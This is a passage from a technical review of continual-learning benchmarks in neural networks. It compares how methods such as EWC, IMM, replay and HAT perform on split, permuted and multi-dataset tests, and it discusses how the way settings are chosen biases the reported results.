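"Class-incremental" describes only what task information the network receives at test time. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), for example, withholds the task label at test time but needs it during training to compute its loss. Korte and colleagues point out that when a task ends, EWC calculates the importance of each weight and learning without forgetting copies the old network. They also found that papers do not always state what information about tasks a benchmark provides. Two methods in the same column of a results table may therefore depend on different information.

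A network might be able to detect a new task without being told. Farquhar and Gal measured uncertainty by how much predictions varied across VGR's distribution over weights, and found that this uncertainty rose sharply at the start of each Fashion-MNIST task. In a related experiment, they used uncertainty to separate tasks the network had learned from tasks it had not. Measured by the area under a curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, VGR scored 1 and VCL scored 0.76. VCL scored lower because it had become uncertain about tasks it had forgotten. The tasks had abrupt boundaries, so the result may not extend to gradual changes, such as slowly rotating digits.

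### Does a harder dataset help?

Farquhar and Gal argue that using more complex datasets does little to measure progress until researchers fix the design of their tests. Their Fashion-MNIST results support this. The methods that had failed on MNIST also failed on these harder images, and their weakness still did not show when the tester revealed the task. But Fashion-MNIST is a single small dataset with the same image size, number of classes and number of examples as MNIST.

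Even that small change can alter a ranking. Kessler and colleagues compared six methods on class-incremental versions of both datasets. One method, which keeps separate heads and chooses between them by how uncertain each prediction is, came third on the digits with 85.5% and fifth on the clothing with 43.7%. The other five stayed in the same order. The exact drop is uncertain because the method's results on the clothing varied widely between runs.

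Results are more mixed across a larger change of dataset. Van de Ven and colleagues ran the class-incremental test on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes.

| | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 19.9% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 20.6% | 8.2% |
| Replay of generated images | 90.4% | 9.7% |
| Replay of generated features | 94.4% | 25.8% |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 88.8% | 37.6% |
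| Joint baseline | 98.2% | 49.8% |

EWC fails on both digits and photographs, so the digits were enough to reveal its weakness. Replaying generated images works slightly better than replaying stored images on digits, but barely better than no protection on photographs, probably because photographs are much harder to generate. VGR, the most successful method in Farquhar and Gal's experiments, also replays generated images. Their claim therefore holds well for the failure of regularization, but a good score for replay on MNIST may depend heavily on the dataset.

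Harder images also make the task-incremental test more useful. Van de Ven and colleagues compared each shared network with a set of smaller separate networks of the same total size. On Split MNIST, the separate networks reached 99.57% and joint training 99.67%, leaving almost no room to show that sharing helps. *Task agnostic continual learning with Pairwise layer architecture* (2024) likewise reports that most of its methods exceed 99% with multiple heads, and it focuses on the single-head version as more interesting and realistic. On the photographs of Split CIFAR-100, separate networks reached 76.8% and joint training 78.8%. EWC scored 76.3%, no better than separate networks, while learning without forgetting reached 78.6%, a difference that could not be seen on Split MNIST.

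## What happened when the same tasks were built from nine image datasets?

Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A Comprehensive, Application-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in DNNs*, built the same twelve two-task series from each of nine image datasets. They tried seven kinds of network and method, and none avoided catastrophic forgetting on all nine datasets under their rules. But when the two tasks differed only by a pixel shuffle, nearly all of them seemed to work, even a plain network with no protection against forgetting. Most methods had previously been tested on little besides MNIST and its variants. The study therefore cast doubt on whether earlier successes would hold on other images, or if researchers had to choose their settings before seeing the second task.

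### The datasets and the series

The nine datasets are MNIST, EMNIST (a larger collection of handwritten characters), MADBase (handwritten Arabic digits), Devanagari (handwritten letters of the script used for Hindi), NotMNIST (the letters A to J in many fonts), Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and Fruits 360 (fruit photographed from many angles). Fruits 360 has the fewest training images, with 6,148, and NotMNIST has the most, with 529,114. Pfülb and Gepperth kept ten classes from each dataset that had more than ten.

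The nine datasets are less varied than they sound, because six of them show letters or digits. Pfülb and Gepperth kept only the ten largest classes of EMNIST, which are the digits 0 to 9, so it is in effect a bigger MNIST.

Every series has two tasks, and the network must choose among all ten classes at test time. In eight series, it learns five classes and then the other five, divided differently each time, for example 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, or even digits and then odd ones. In three series, it learns nine classes and then the tenth. The remaining series shuffles the pixels of all ten classes one way for the first task and another way for the second. Pfülb and Gepperth included it because they suspected it was much easier than the others.

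The experiments covered a fully connected network and a small convolutional one, each with and without dropout. They also covered EWC, incremental moment matching (IMM, a weight-merging method), and local winner takes all (LWTA), a network in which only the stronger unit of each pair passes on its output.

### Choosing settings without the second task

The rules imitate the conditions for a robot or other device that has to learn new classes while in use. It can't store old data, it has no information about later tasks, and the computation needed for an update must not grow with the number of earlier tasks. These rules exclude replay methods, which had the best results on Split MNIST, so the conclusion that no method avoids forgetting doesn't apply to them.

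Pfülb and Gepperth trained a separate network on the first task for each combination of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on that task. For fully connected networks, the settings were the learning rate, the number of hidden layers (two or three) and their width (200, 400 or 800 units). They then trained the chosen network on the second task for ten passes, trying several new learning rates.

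This procedure selects networks that learn the first task well, whether or not they will remember it. On an easy dataset such as MNIST, many combinations reach almost the same accuracy, so a tiny difference in accuracy can determine which of two networks is selected, even if they will forget very differently.

During the second task, Pfülb and Gepperth measured accuracy on test images of all ten classes. The "best" score is the highest accuracy reached, and the "last" score is the accuracy at the end of training. A device in use could not obtain the "best" score, because it would need labeled images of the old classes to know when to stop training.

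Even the "last" score involves some hindsight. By Pfülb and Gepperth's description, they reported the result for whichever second learning rate gave the highest accuracy on old and new classes together. This favors the methods, so their failures are more convincing.

### How to read the scores

If the classes are equally common, the score is a weighted average of accuracy on the old and new classes:

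$$\text{Score}=w\,a_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of classes in the first task, which is 0.5 for a 5+5 split and 0.9 for a 9+1 split.

On a 5+5 split, a network that has learned the first five classes perfectly and none of the others scores 0.5. If it then learns the other five and forgets the first five, it still scores 0.5. A score of about 0.5 therefore shows that the network knows only half the classes, but not which half.

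On a 9+1 split, the network scores 0.9 before it learns anything from the second task, and 0.1 if it ends up knowing only the new class. A "best" score of 0.9 with a "last" score of 0.1 therefore means that training on the new class made the network forget the other nine. So Pfülb and Gepperth treat "best" scores below 0.9 on 9+1 splits, and below 0.5 on 5+5 splits and shuffles, as signs of catastrophic forgetting.

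The table gives "best" and "last" scores for a plain fully connected network and for EWC. IMM has a single score because it merges two finished networks.

| | Plain, 5+5 | Plain, 9+1 | EWC, 5+5 | EWC, 9+1 | IMM, 5+5 | IMM, 9+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.88 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
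| Devanagari | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.23 | 0.88 / 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| SVHN | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.60 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

Each figure in the table is the worst result among the eight 5+5 splits or the three 9+1 splits, because Pfülb and Gepperth reasoned that one clear case is enough to show that a method forgets catastrophically. The table is therefore a poor guide to typical performance. It also makes 5+5 splits look somewhat harder than they are compared with 9+1 splits, since the worst of eight results tends to be lower than the worst of three.

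The plain network's scores on MNIST are almost exactly what complete forgetting would produce. On the 5+5 splits, a network that had forgotten every old digit but learned the new ones would score about 0.5. EWC's "last" score on those splits was 0.31, so in at least one of them it must also have ended the second task without properly learning the new digits.

### One new class or five

EWC did much better with one new digit than with five. Its "best" score of 0.99 on the 9+1 splits means that at some point the network could recognize all ten digits. By the end, the worst score had fallen to 0.71. If the network classified the new digit perfectly, its accuracy on the old nine was about 68%, since (0.71 − 0.10) / 0.9 ≈ 0.68.

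This partial success depended on the dataset. EWC's "best" score on 9+1 splits passed 0.9 on only three of the nine datasets, all of handwritten digits: MNIST (0.99), MADBase (0.99) and EMNIST (0.92). On the other six, it was at most 0.88. On Devanagari, EWC ended at 0.09, although the same kind of network reached 99% when it trained on all ten letters together. A researcher who tested EWC only on MNIST would have wrongly expected it to keep most of its accuracy when one new handwritten letter was added.

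Pfülb and Gepperth point to the amount of new data to explain why one new class is easier than five. The second task of a 9+1 split contains only about a tenth of the images. With ten passes in batches of 100, one new MNIST digit means about 550 weight updates, compared with about 2,750 for five, so EWC's penalty has to limit forgetting over far fewer updates.

The plain network still forgot what it had learned, despite the small amount of training. When every image in a batch has the same label, the network can get them all right by raising the score for that label regardless of the image. It then predicts that label for every image, which explains "last" scores of about 0.10.

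### What weight merging achieved

In its "mean" form, IMM takes a weighted average of the weights of the networks trained on the two tasks. Its "mode" form, used in the table above, also takes account of how important each weight is to each network:

$$\theta_i=\frac{(1-\alpha)F_{1,i}\,\theta_{1,i}+\alpha F_{2,i}\,\theta_{2,i}}{(1-\alpha)F_{1,i}+\alpha F_{2,i}}$$

Here $\theta_{1,i}$ and $\theta_{2,i}$ are the values of weight $i$ in the two networks, $F_{1,i}$ and $F_{2,i}$ are the same Fisher estimates of importance that EWC uses, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the tasks. Suppose a weight is 0.2 in the old network, with importance 9, and 1.0 in the new one, with importance 1. A plain average gives 0.6. With $\alpha=0.5$, the mode form gives 0.28, which is much closer to the value in the old network, where the weight is more important.

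On 5+5 splits, IMM was clearly the best method in the study. Its score of 0.84 on MNIST means the merged network correctly classified many digits from both halves, even in the worst split. It scored 0.91 on MADBase but only 0.31 on CIFAR-10, barely above the plain network's 0.30.

On 9+1 splits, IMM passed Pfülb and Gepperth's threshold of 0.9 only on MADBase. On MNIST it scored 0.87, slightly less than a network would score if it had learned nine digits but was never trained on the tenth. These figures don't support their claim that IMM, though impractical, is effective for all their series.

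The second part is better supported. Choosing a good value of $\alpha$ required test images of the old classes, and Pfülb and Gepperth could not predict it from the relative sizes of the two tasks. Calculating the Fisher estimates could also take over four hours and eight gigabytes of memory, so they ran IMM on only six datasets. They suggest keeping a small sample of old images to choose $\alpha$, or to decide when to stop training with EWC. That may be sensible, but a device that can keep such a sample can also replay it, and replay beat every regularization method in van de Ven and Tolias's class-incremental tests.

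### Forgetting or a weak network?

Pfülb and Gepperth conclude that the pixel shuffle caused no catastrophic forgetting in any model on any dataset. Several of their scores seem to contradict this. On shuffled CIFAR-10 and SVHN, three "best" scores fall below the paper's own threshold of 0.5, and one network's score on shuffled fruit drops from 0.98 to 0.12.

Most of these cases look different beside the joint baselines in the paper's appendix.

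| Shuffled dataset and network | "Best" / "last" | Joint baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected with dropout | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, EWC | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.51 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SVHN, EWC | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Fruits 360, LWTA | 0.98 / 0.12 | 0.99 |

The dropout network scored as well on CIFAR-10 in sequence as in joint training because it was too weak for the dataset. The convolutional network never learned SVHN, where always naming the most common digit would score about 0.20.

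EWC on SVHN is a more serious exception. It scored 0.29, 15 points below a joint baseline that was already low. A network that matched the baseline on the new shuffle and guessed among ten digits on the old one would score about 0.27. Forgetting is therefore a plausible explanation, though failing to learn the new shuffle could produce the same score.

The drop to 0.12 on Fruits 360 probably came from unstable training rather than from forgetting the old shuffle. A network that had forgotten only the old shuffle would still have scored about 0.55, but this one had lost the new shuffle too. The conclusion about shuffles therefore holds for most of the results, with at least one doubtful case. As Pfülb and Gepperth acknowledge, it also applies only to sequences of two tasks. Longer permuted series do cause clear forgetting.

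Weak networks also make the class-split results harder to interpret. On the 5+5 splits of CIFAR-10, the plain network's "best" score was 0.30 and its joint baseline was 0.50. The low joint baseline accounts for much of the distance from a perfect score, but the other 20 points were lost by learning in sequence. EWC scored 0.32, which is 91% of its joint baseline of 0.35, but that percentage is misleading because a network that gets 64% of the first five classes right and none of the others also scores 0.32.

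The joint baselines are not always reliable either. On shuffled Devanagari letters, the convolutional network reached 0.95 when trained on the tasks in sequence but only 0.12 when trained on them jointly. On shuffled SVHN, the version with dropout reached 0.84 in sequence and 0.20 jointly. Joint training evidently failed in both cases, so these baselines can't serve as upper bounds for sequential training.

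The choice of networks limits what the harder datasets add. The fully connected networks had at most three hidden layers, the convolutional ones had two convolutional layers, and none were pretrained on other images. Low scores on CIFAR-10 and SVHN partly reflect these choices. Devanagari gives cleaner evidence of forgetting, because the fully connected networks learned it well in joint training but forgot nearly everything when trained on the tasks in sequence.

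### How much hindsight helped on MNIST

A year earlier, in *Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pfülb, Gepperth and colleagues (2018) had used MNIST alone to measure how much hindsight improves results on the same twelve series. With hindsight, they chose each method's settings and stopping point to give the highest accuracy on all digits. Without it, they chose the settings on the first task and stopped training once accuracy on the second had reached 99% of its peak. The table gives the range over the splits.

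| | With hindsight | Without hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, 5+5 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.48–0.62 |
| Plain network, 5+5 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.47–0.50 |
| EWC, 9+1 | 1.00 | 0.82–0.97 |
| Plain network, 9+1 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.10–0.23 |
| EWC, shuffle | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Plain network, shuffle | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On the 5+5 splits, EWC seems to nearly solve the problem when its settings are chosen with hindsight, but it nearly fails otherwise. The network, method and images are the same in both columns. This difference disappears when the pixels are shuffled instead, because every choice of settings works.

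The choice of settings seems to matter more than the choice of stopping point. The later study's "best" score uses the ideal stopping point, but with settings chosen on the first task. EWC's lowest "best" score on the MNIST 5+5 splits was 0.50, compared with 0.89 when Pfülb and colleagues also chose the settings in hindsight. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies trained for different lengths of time.

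EWC's high scores with hindsight are surprising, because it failed on the usual five pairs of digits even though van de Ven and Tolias also chose its penalty strength in hindsight. A single change of task may make the problem easier, and Pfülb and colleagues could stop training at the most favorable moment, when the network had learned some of the new digits and not yet lost the old ones. Their results are a reason for caution with two-task tests, as Farquhar and Gal also argued.

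### Birds and sounds

Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, had already compared methods on MNIST and two much harder datasets, one of 200 bird species with about 30 training photographs each, and one of ten-second sound clips in 100 classes. They used features from large networks trained on other data instead of raw photographs and sounds, which largely avoids the problem of networks too weak to learn anything. Joint training of their plain network reached 62.1% on the birds and 46.1% on the sounds.

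In the first of three experiments, the network learned ten tasks, each with the inputs shuffled differently. In the second, it learned half of a dataset's classes and then the rest one at a time. In the third, it learned the bird dataset and then the sound dataset, or the reverse.

Their main measure compares accuracy on everything learned so far with the accuracy of joint training, and averages the result over the series:

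$$\Omega_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{a_t}{a_{\text{joint}}}$$

Here $a_t$ is accuracy on all the test data for tasks 1 to $t$, and $a_{\text{joint}}$ is the accuracy of a plain network trained offline on the data of the first task. A score of 1 means the network matched this baseline throughout. Unlike final accuracy, the score also rises when the network does well early in the series.

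PathNet, in the table below, finds a route through part of the network for each task and then freezes the weights on that route. It needs the task label at test time, so Kemker and colleagues left it out of the experiment with new classes. GeppNet stores all the old training data and replays it.

| | MNIST | Birds | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs: plain network | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.446 |
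| Shuffled inputs: EWC | 0.746 | 0.762 | 0.251 |
| Shuffled inputs: PathNet | 0.848 | 0.655 | 0.615 |
| Shuffled inputs: GeppNet | 0.364 | 0.145 | 0.343 |
| New classes one at a time: plain network | 0.181 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| New classes one at a time: EWC | 0.133 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| New classes one at a time: GeppNet | 0.922 | 0.585 | 0.947 |

The ranking of methods depended on the dataset, even with shuffled inputs. EWC was slightly better than the plain network on MNIST, much better on birds and much worse on sounds. EWC's success on permuted MNIST therefore doesn't guarantee success on permuted versions of other data.

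Kemker and colleagues suggest that EWC works better when features are less redundant. By their measure, 22% of the bird features are non-redundant, compared with 10% of the sound features and 5% of the MNIST pixels. This fits EWC's success on birds but not its failure on sounds. The MNIST pixels are even more redundant than the sound features, yet EWC did not perform worse than the plain network on MNIST.

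The experiment with new classes gave more consistent results. EWC failed on all three datasets and GeppNet did far better, so MNIST was enough to show the difference. GeppNet's normalized score was slightly higher on sounds than on digits, so harder data did not always lower the scores. But GeppNet needed far more storage than EWC (190 megabytes on MNIST, compared with about 4) and far more training time (1,123 minutes on the birds, compared with 13).

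With EWC, the network forgot little when it switched between birds and sounds. The plain network's accuracy on birds fell from 61.8% to 20.3% after it learned the sounds, while EWC's fell only from 64.3% to 58.6%. In the opposite order, EWC's accuracy on sounds went from 47.4% to 47.1%. This is probably because the two kinds of input are easy to tell apart. Kemker and colleagues added 768 zeros to each sound example to make it as long as a bird example, and those zeros alone could be enough to identify the dataset. In this respect the experiment is more like permuted MNIST than like learning new species of bird.

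Using validation images from earlier tasks also affected EWC's results. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used these images to limit forgetting in the original EWC experiments, and when Kemker and colleagues did the same, they got similar results on permuted MNIST. In their main comparison, Kemker and colleagues withheld the images to treat all methods equally, and EWC's advantage over a plain network on MNIST was small.

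They also repeated the experiments on birds and sounds with the network size tuned separately for each method, and report that none of their conclusions about the best methods changed. This is hard to accept for shuffled bird features, where tuning the size lowered EWC's score from 0.762, the best at the original size, to 0.525, below the plain network's 0.619. The best score after tuning was 0.732, from a method that activates only a few units at a time and had scored 0.184 at the original size. That method needed about 209 megabytes, so comparing methods at equal memory may still be fairer. But the ranking of methods on this test clearly depends on how large each network is allowed to be.

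### Later work on choosing settings

The principle behind Pfülb and Gepperth's rule is now familiar. A thesis on replay, *Continual Learning* (2020), argues that researchers should choose settings using only present and past tasks, and should test a method on a different series from the one they designed it on. Most researchers still try many settings on the whole series and report the best result. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) warns that such results may be impossible to reproduce in real use, where the data pass only once. It describes two alternatives, tuning on the first of two tasks and tuning on a separate short series. Chaudhry and colleagues did the second in their permuted and rotated MNIST experiments.

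Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, found that the first task usually contains enough information to choose good settings for replay methods. They tested five such methods on class splits of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and CORe50 (photographs of everyday objects), with 5,120 stored images. Choosing settings on the first task instead of the whole series lowered class-incremental accuracy by only 0.62 points on average. The loss was 0.39 points on series of 20 tasks with two to ten classes each, where they had expected adapting the settings to each task to help more.

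Final accuracy varied widely between settings, so the result was not due to all settings being equally good. Choosing settings on the first task also takes much less computation. For one method, DER++, they compared 90 combinations of settings. Trying all of them on a ten-task series means training on 900 tasks, while trying them on the first task and then training once on the full series means training on about 100.

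This seems to contradict Pfülb and Gepperth, but the two studies tested different kinds of method. With plain replay, the main setting is the learning rate, and a rate that suits the first task often suits later ones. EWC's penalty has no effect until the second task, so results on the first task can't show how strong it should be. Pfülb and Gepperth didn't tune the penalty strength separately, but set it to the inverse of the second task's learning rate.

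Even replay methods had some large losses that don't show in the average. DER++, which has two settings to choose besides the learning rate, fell from 51.9% to 46.1% on CORe50 and from 39.9% to 36.0% on Tiny ImageNet. Plain replay improved slightly on both. Lee, Hellan and colleagues also note that the approach would fail if the first task were a poor guide to the rest, which didn't happen in their benchmarks. Such a failure is less likely when the tasks are all split from one dataset.

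Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned each method's settings on one set of classes, then tested it with those settings on different classes, keeping the number and size of the tasks the same. In one comparison, both sets came from ImageNet and had 100 classes each. In others, they tuned on CIFAR-100 classes and tested on ImageNet classes, or the reverse. For each method they tried 30 random combinations of settings, each with five class orders, and ran more than 8,000 experiments in all.

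On the classes used for tuning, newer methods generally beat older ones, as their papers had reported. On the new ImageNet classes, three of the newest methods did clearly worse than several older ones, and one of the three sometimes failed to train at all. Another method stayed ahead in most tests, but it enlarges the network by adding a new part for each task. Cha and Cho conclude that the usual procedure overestimates how well many methods work, especially recent ones. Their result fits the losses of DER++, since a method with more settings gives researchers more ways to fit it to the series they tune it on.

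Another approach adjusts the settings before each new task. As Lee, Hellan and colleagues describe it, De Lange and colleagues start with the settings that should protect old tasks most, then relax them until the network learns the new task well enough. This requires no old images, so researchers can use it to choose EWC's penalty strength under Pfülb and Gepperth's rules. But they must know which way to change each setting and decide how much accuracy on the new task is enough. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses a version of this approach. Before each task, its method measures the best accuracy that ordinary training can reach on the new data, and it carries penalty strengths forward from earlier tasks.

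Papers still differ in 2026 in how they choose settings. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* chooses them on the first task, citing Cha and Cho as well as Lee, Hellan and colleagues in support. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) tunes every method separately for each dataset and split, using validation images from all classes. It keeps the test images out of the tuning, but the chosen settings still depend on classes the network has not yet been trained on.

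The issue also arises when fine-tuning language models. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that different learning rates and batch sizes can produce similar gains on a new task but very different amounts of forgetting. A developer can't identify the better setting from accuracy on the new task alone, but can if they have kept some test examples of the model's earlier abilities, even without training on them.

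## What do sequences of whole datasets reveal about forgetting?

Pfülb and Gepperth used nine datasets but trained each network on only one. In a dataset sequence, one network learns several, such as handwritten digits, then clothing, then photographs of animals. These sequences reveal failures that mostly don't show up with splits and shuffles of a single dataset. Some methods preserve performance on old tasks but can't properly learn a dataset that looks different, and others gain nothing when a familiar dataset returns. The order of the datasets can also matter far more than the order of the classes within one dataset.

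Several things can change at once between two tasks. From MNIST to SVHN, the labels are still the digits 0 to 9, but the images change from handwriting to color photographs of house numbers. From MNIST to Fashion-MNIST, the image format stays the same but the labels change meaning, so the fourth output stands for a 3 in one task and a dress in the next. Difficulty also changes. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) trained the same kind of network separately on each of eight datasets and reached 99.5% on MNIST but only 52.7% on CIFAR-100. When they compressed these networks, MNIST needed 1.2% of the weights and CIFAR-100 needed 21.4%.

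### The main suites

Serrà and colleagues built their eight-dataset series because they distrusted the usual tests. They cite a suggestion that permuted MNIST favors some methods, because so many MNIST pixels are close to zero that a method can easily find the important weights and freeze them without interfering with the next permutation. They also argue that splitting one dataset by class unrealistically assumes that all the data come from one source, and that two-task tests can't show what happens over a longer series. Their datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FaceScrub (faces of 100 people), Fashion-MNIST, notMNIST, MNIST, SVHN and German traffic signs.

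A shorter series uses MNIST, SVHN, notMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (2020) uses one fixed order, as earlier work did, starting with MNIST and ending with CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Continual Learning* (Ebrahimi, Meier and colleagues, 2020) averages results over five random orders instead.

*Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) introduces CTrL, a benchmark that tests whether a network can reuse what it has learned. CTrL draws on seven datasets: MNIST, a colored version of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of textures. It has five short task sequences, each testing one kind of transfer, and a long sequence of 100 tasks.

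*NEVIS'22* (Bornschein, Galashov and colleagues, 2022) is much larger, with 106 datasets and about eight million images. Bornschein and colleagues wanted tasks that no one had picked to suit a particular method, so they sampled up to 90 computer vision papers from each year between 1989 and 2021 and kept the public classification datasets those papers used. The network learns the datasets in order of publication. A dataset that reappears within ten years counts only once, but ImageNet appears in both 2011 and 2021, so researchers can check whether a network learns it faster the second time.

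NEVIS'22 allows unlimited use of old data because Bornschein and colleagues consider storage cheap compared with computation. It scores methods on their error and the computation they use, including the computation spent searching for good settings. It therefore mainly tests whether past learning improves new learning or reduces the computation it needs, and only secondarily tests forgetting. Methods that fine-tune a network from earlier tasks did well, but the methods tested could not benefit from a large number of small datasets. The fixed order also makes some questions hard to answer, because datasets tend to get larger over the years.

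Two other suites start from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images and can classify new images by comparing them with the names of the classes. The first is a series of eleven datasets that includes aircraft, cars, flowers, food, satellite images and MNIST. When a network starts from random weights, the entries above the diagonal of its accuracy matrix are mostly near chance, because it has not yet trained on those tasks. CLIP starts with useful accuracy on many of them, so a drop above the diagonal means that fine-tuning has damaged its general ability. The second suite, FoMo-in-Flux, extends this approach to 63 datasets, limits computation, and measures both how much the model gains on new data and how well it still classifies datasets it never trained on.

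| | Datasets | Scenario | Starting model | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues | 8 | Task-incremental | Random weights | Forgetting ratio |
| Five-dataset series | 5 | Task- or class-incremental | Usually random weights | Accuracy, backward transfer |
| CTrL | 7 | Task-incremental | Random weights | Accuracy, transfer, memory, computation |
| NEVIS'22 | 106 | Datasets in order of publication, old data allowed | Random weights or pretrained | Error, computation |
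| Vision-language series | 11 | Usually task-incremental | CLIP | Accuracy before and after learning each dataset |
| FoMo-in-Flux | 63 | New data in stages, old data allowed | CLIP | Gains on new data, retained general ability |

### Eight datasets in random order

Serrà and colleagues used their series to test hard attention to the task (HAT), a method that reserves parts of a network for each task. Every hidden unit has a gate for each task, with the value

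$$a=\sigma(s\,e)$$

where $e$ is a number learned in training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $s$ is a scale factor. At test time $s$ is large, so nearly every gate is fully open or fully closed. When the network trains on a later task, HAT changes the gradient $g_{ij}$ of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ to

$$g'_{ij}=\left[1-\min(a_i,a_j)\right]g_{ij}$$

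where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the largest values these units' gates have had on earlier tasks. If earlier tasks used both units, the bracket is zero and the weight can't change. If they left either unit unused, the weight is free. An extra penalty discourages each task from taking more unused units than it needs.

They compared HAT with older methods in ten runs, each with a different random task order, and gave every method a network of about 7.1 million weights. At test time, they supplied the identity of the task. They scored the results with a new measure, the forgetting ratio, which is 0 when a method matches joint training and −1 when it does no better than guessing. The last column of the table shows their results after eight tasks in a sequence of ten made from groups of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes.

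| | Two datasets | Eight datasets | Eight CIFAR tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | −0.14 | −0.80 | −0.64 |
| Plain network | −0.20 | −0.66 | −0.32 |
| Plain network, all but last layer frozen | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.41 |
| IMM, mean form | −0.12 | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| EWC | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| PathNet | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
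| HAT | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

Learning without forgetting did better than a plain network after two datasets but worse after eight, so a two-task test would have been misleading. The plain network lost about twice as much on eight datasets as on eight CIFAR tasks. Continuing to train the whole network worked better than freezing all but the last layer on the CIFAR tasks, but worse on the datasets, presumably because each new dataset changed the shared features so much that the old output layers could no longer use them.

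The ranking of the older methods changed too. EWC was the best of them on the CIFAR tasks, but it came behind progressive networks and PathNet on the datasets. Progressive networks add a new set of layers for each task and freeze the old ones. Both methods divide the network's capacity among the tasks in advance, so each of the ten CIFAR tasks got a smaller share than each of the eight datasets. That could explain part of the change. PathNet's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 on the datasets.

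The forgetting ratio reflects poor learning as well as forgetting. Progressive networks can't forget, because their old weights never change, yet they scored −0.10 after the first dataset, when there was nothing to forget. Their final −0.11 therefore measures how much worse they learned each dataset than a jointly trained network did.

EWC and HAT both scored high on permuted MNIST with ten tasks, where the largest networks in the comparison reached 96.9% with EWC and 98.6% with HAT. On the eight datasets, EWC lost a quarter of the gap in accuracy between joint training and guessing, and HAT lost a sixteenth.

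### Poor learning as well as forgetting

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their own method with UCB and plain training on the five-dataset series. Their method combines one module that all tasks share with a small private module for each task. They train a second network to predict the task from the shared features, and they train the shared module to make that prediction fail, which pushes task-specific information into the private modules. UCB is a Bayesian method that changes a weight less when the weight's value is more certain. All three methods used a separate output layer for each task and received the task label.

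| | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.3% | −42.1 |
| UCB | 76.3% | −1.3 |
| Shared and private modules | 78.6% | −0.01 |

The plain network did badly even though it received the task's identity at test time. With the same information, van de Ven and Tolias's plain network had reached 87% on Split MNIST. Part of the difference is that random guessing scores 50% on a pair of digits and only about 10% on one of these datasets.

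Forgetting explains only part of the plain network's low final accuracy. Its accuracy on each dataset just after learning it averaged about 61%, calculated from its final accuracy and backward transfer (27.3 + 0.8 × 42.1). The average for the method with private modules was about 79%. So about 18 of the 51 points between their final accuracies came from the plain network learning the datasets less well in the first place.

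On the five datasets, the plain network both forgot and had trouble learning, but on Split CIFAR-100 in the same paper, its only problem was forgetting. It ended 20 CIFAR-100 tasks at 34.7% with a backward transfer of −48.6, which means its learning accuracy was about 81%, even higher than that of the method with private modules. The trouble learning could be due to interference from earlier datasets or a learning rate that suited some datasets better than others. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no joint baseline on the five datasets that would help to separate these causes.

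### When a familiar dataset returns

CTrL provides better evidence of interference, because it compares each network with a new one trained on the last task alone. Veniat and colleagues define transfer as

$$\text{Transfer}=A(\text{last task after the whole series})-A(\text{last task alone})$$

In four of the short series, the last task is a version of the first, with four unrelated datasets in between. Depending on the series, the last task has a tenth of the first task's data (400 images instead of 4,000), ten times as much data, a new background color, or shuffled labels. In the fifth series, the last task is CIFAR-10, which is unlike any of the earlier tasks.

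Their own method builds a network from blocks and never changes a block after training it on a task. For a new task, it first finds the earlier network whose features classify the new images best. It then tries keeping different numbers of that network's lower blocks, training new blocks on top each time, and chooses the version with the best validation accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the last task.

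| Last task | New network | Plain network | Frozen, new output layer | EWC | Reusable blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task again, a tenth of the data | 36% | 37% | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| First task again, ten times the data | 71% | 58% | 43% | 42% | 72% |
| First task, new background color | 60% | 57% | 39% | 87% | 62% |
| First task, labels shuffled | 37% | 36% | 70% | 68% | 70% |
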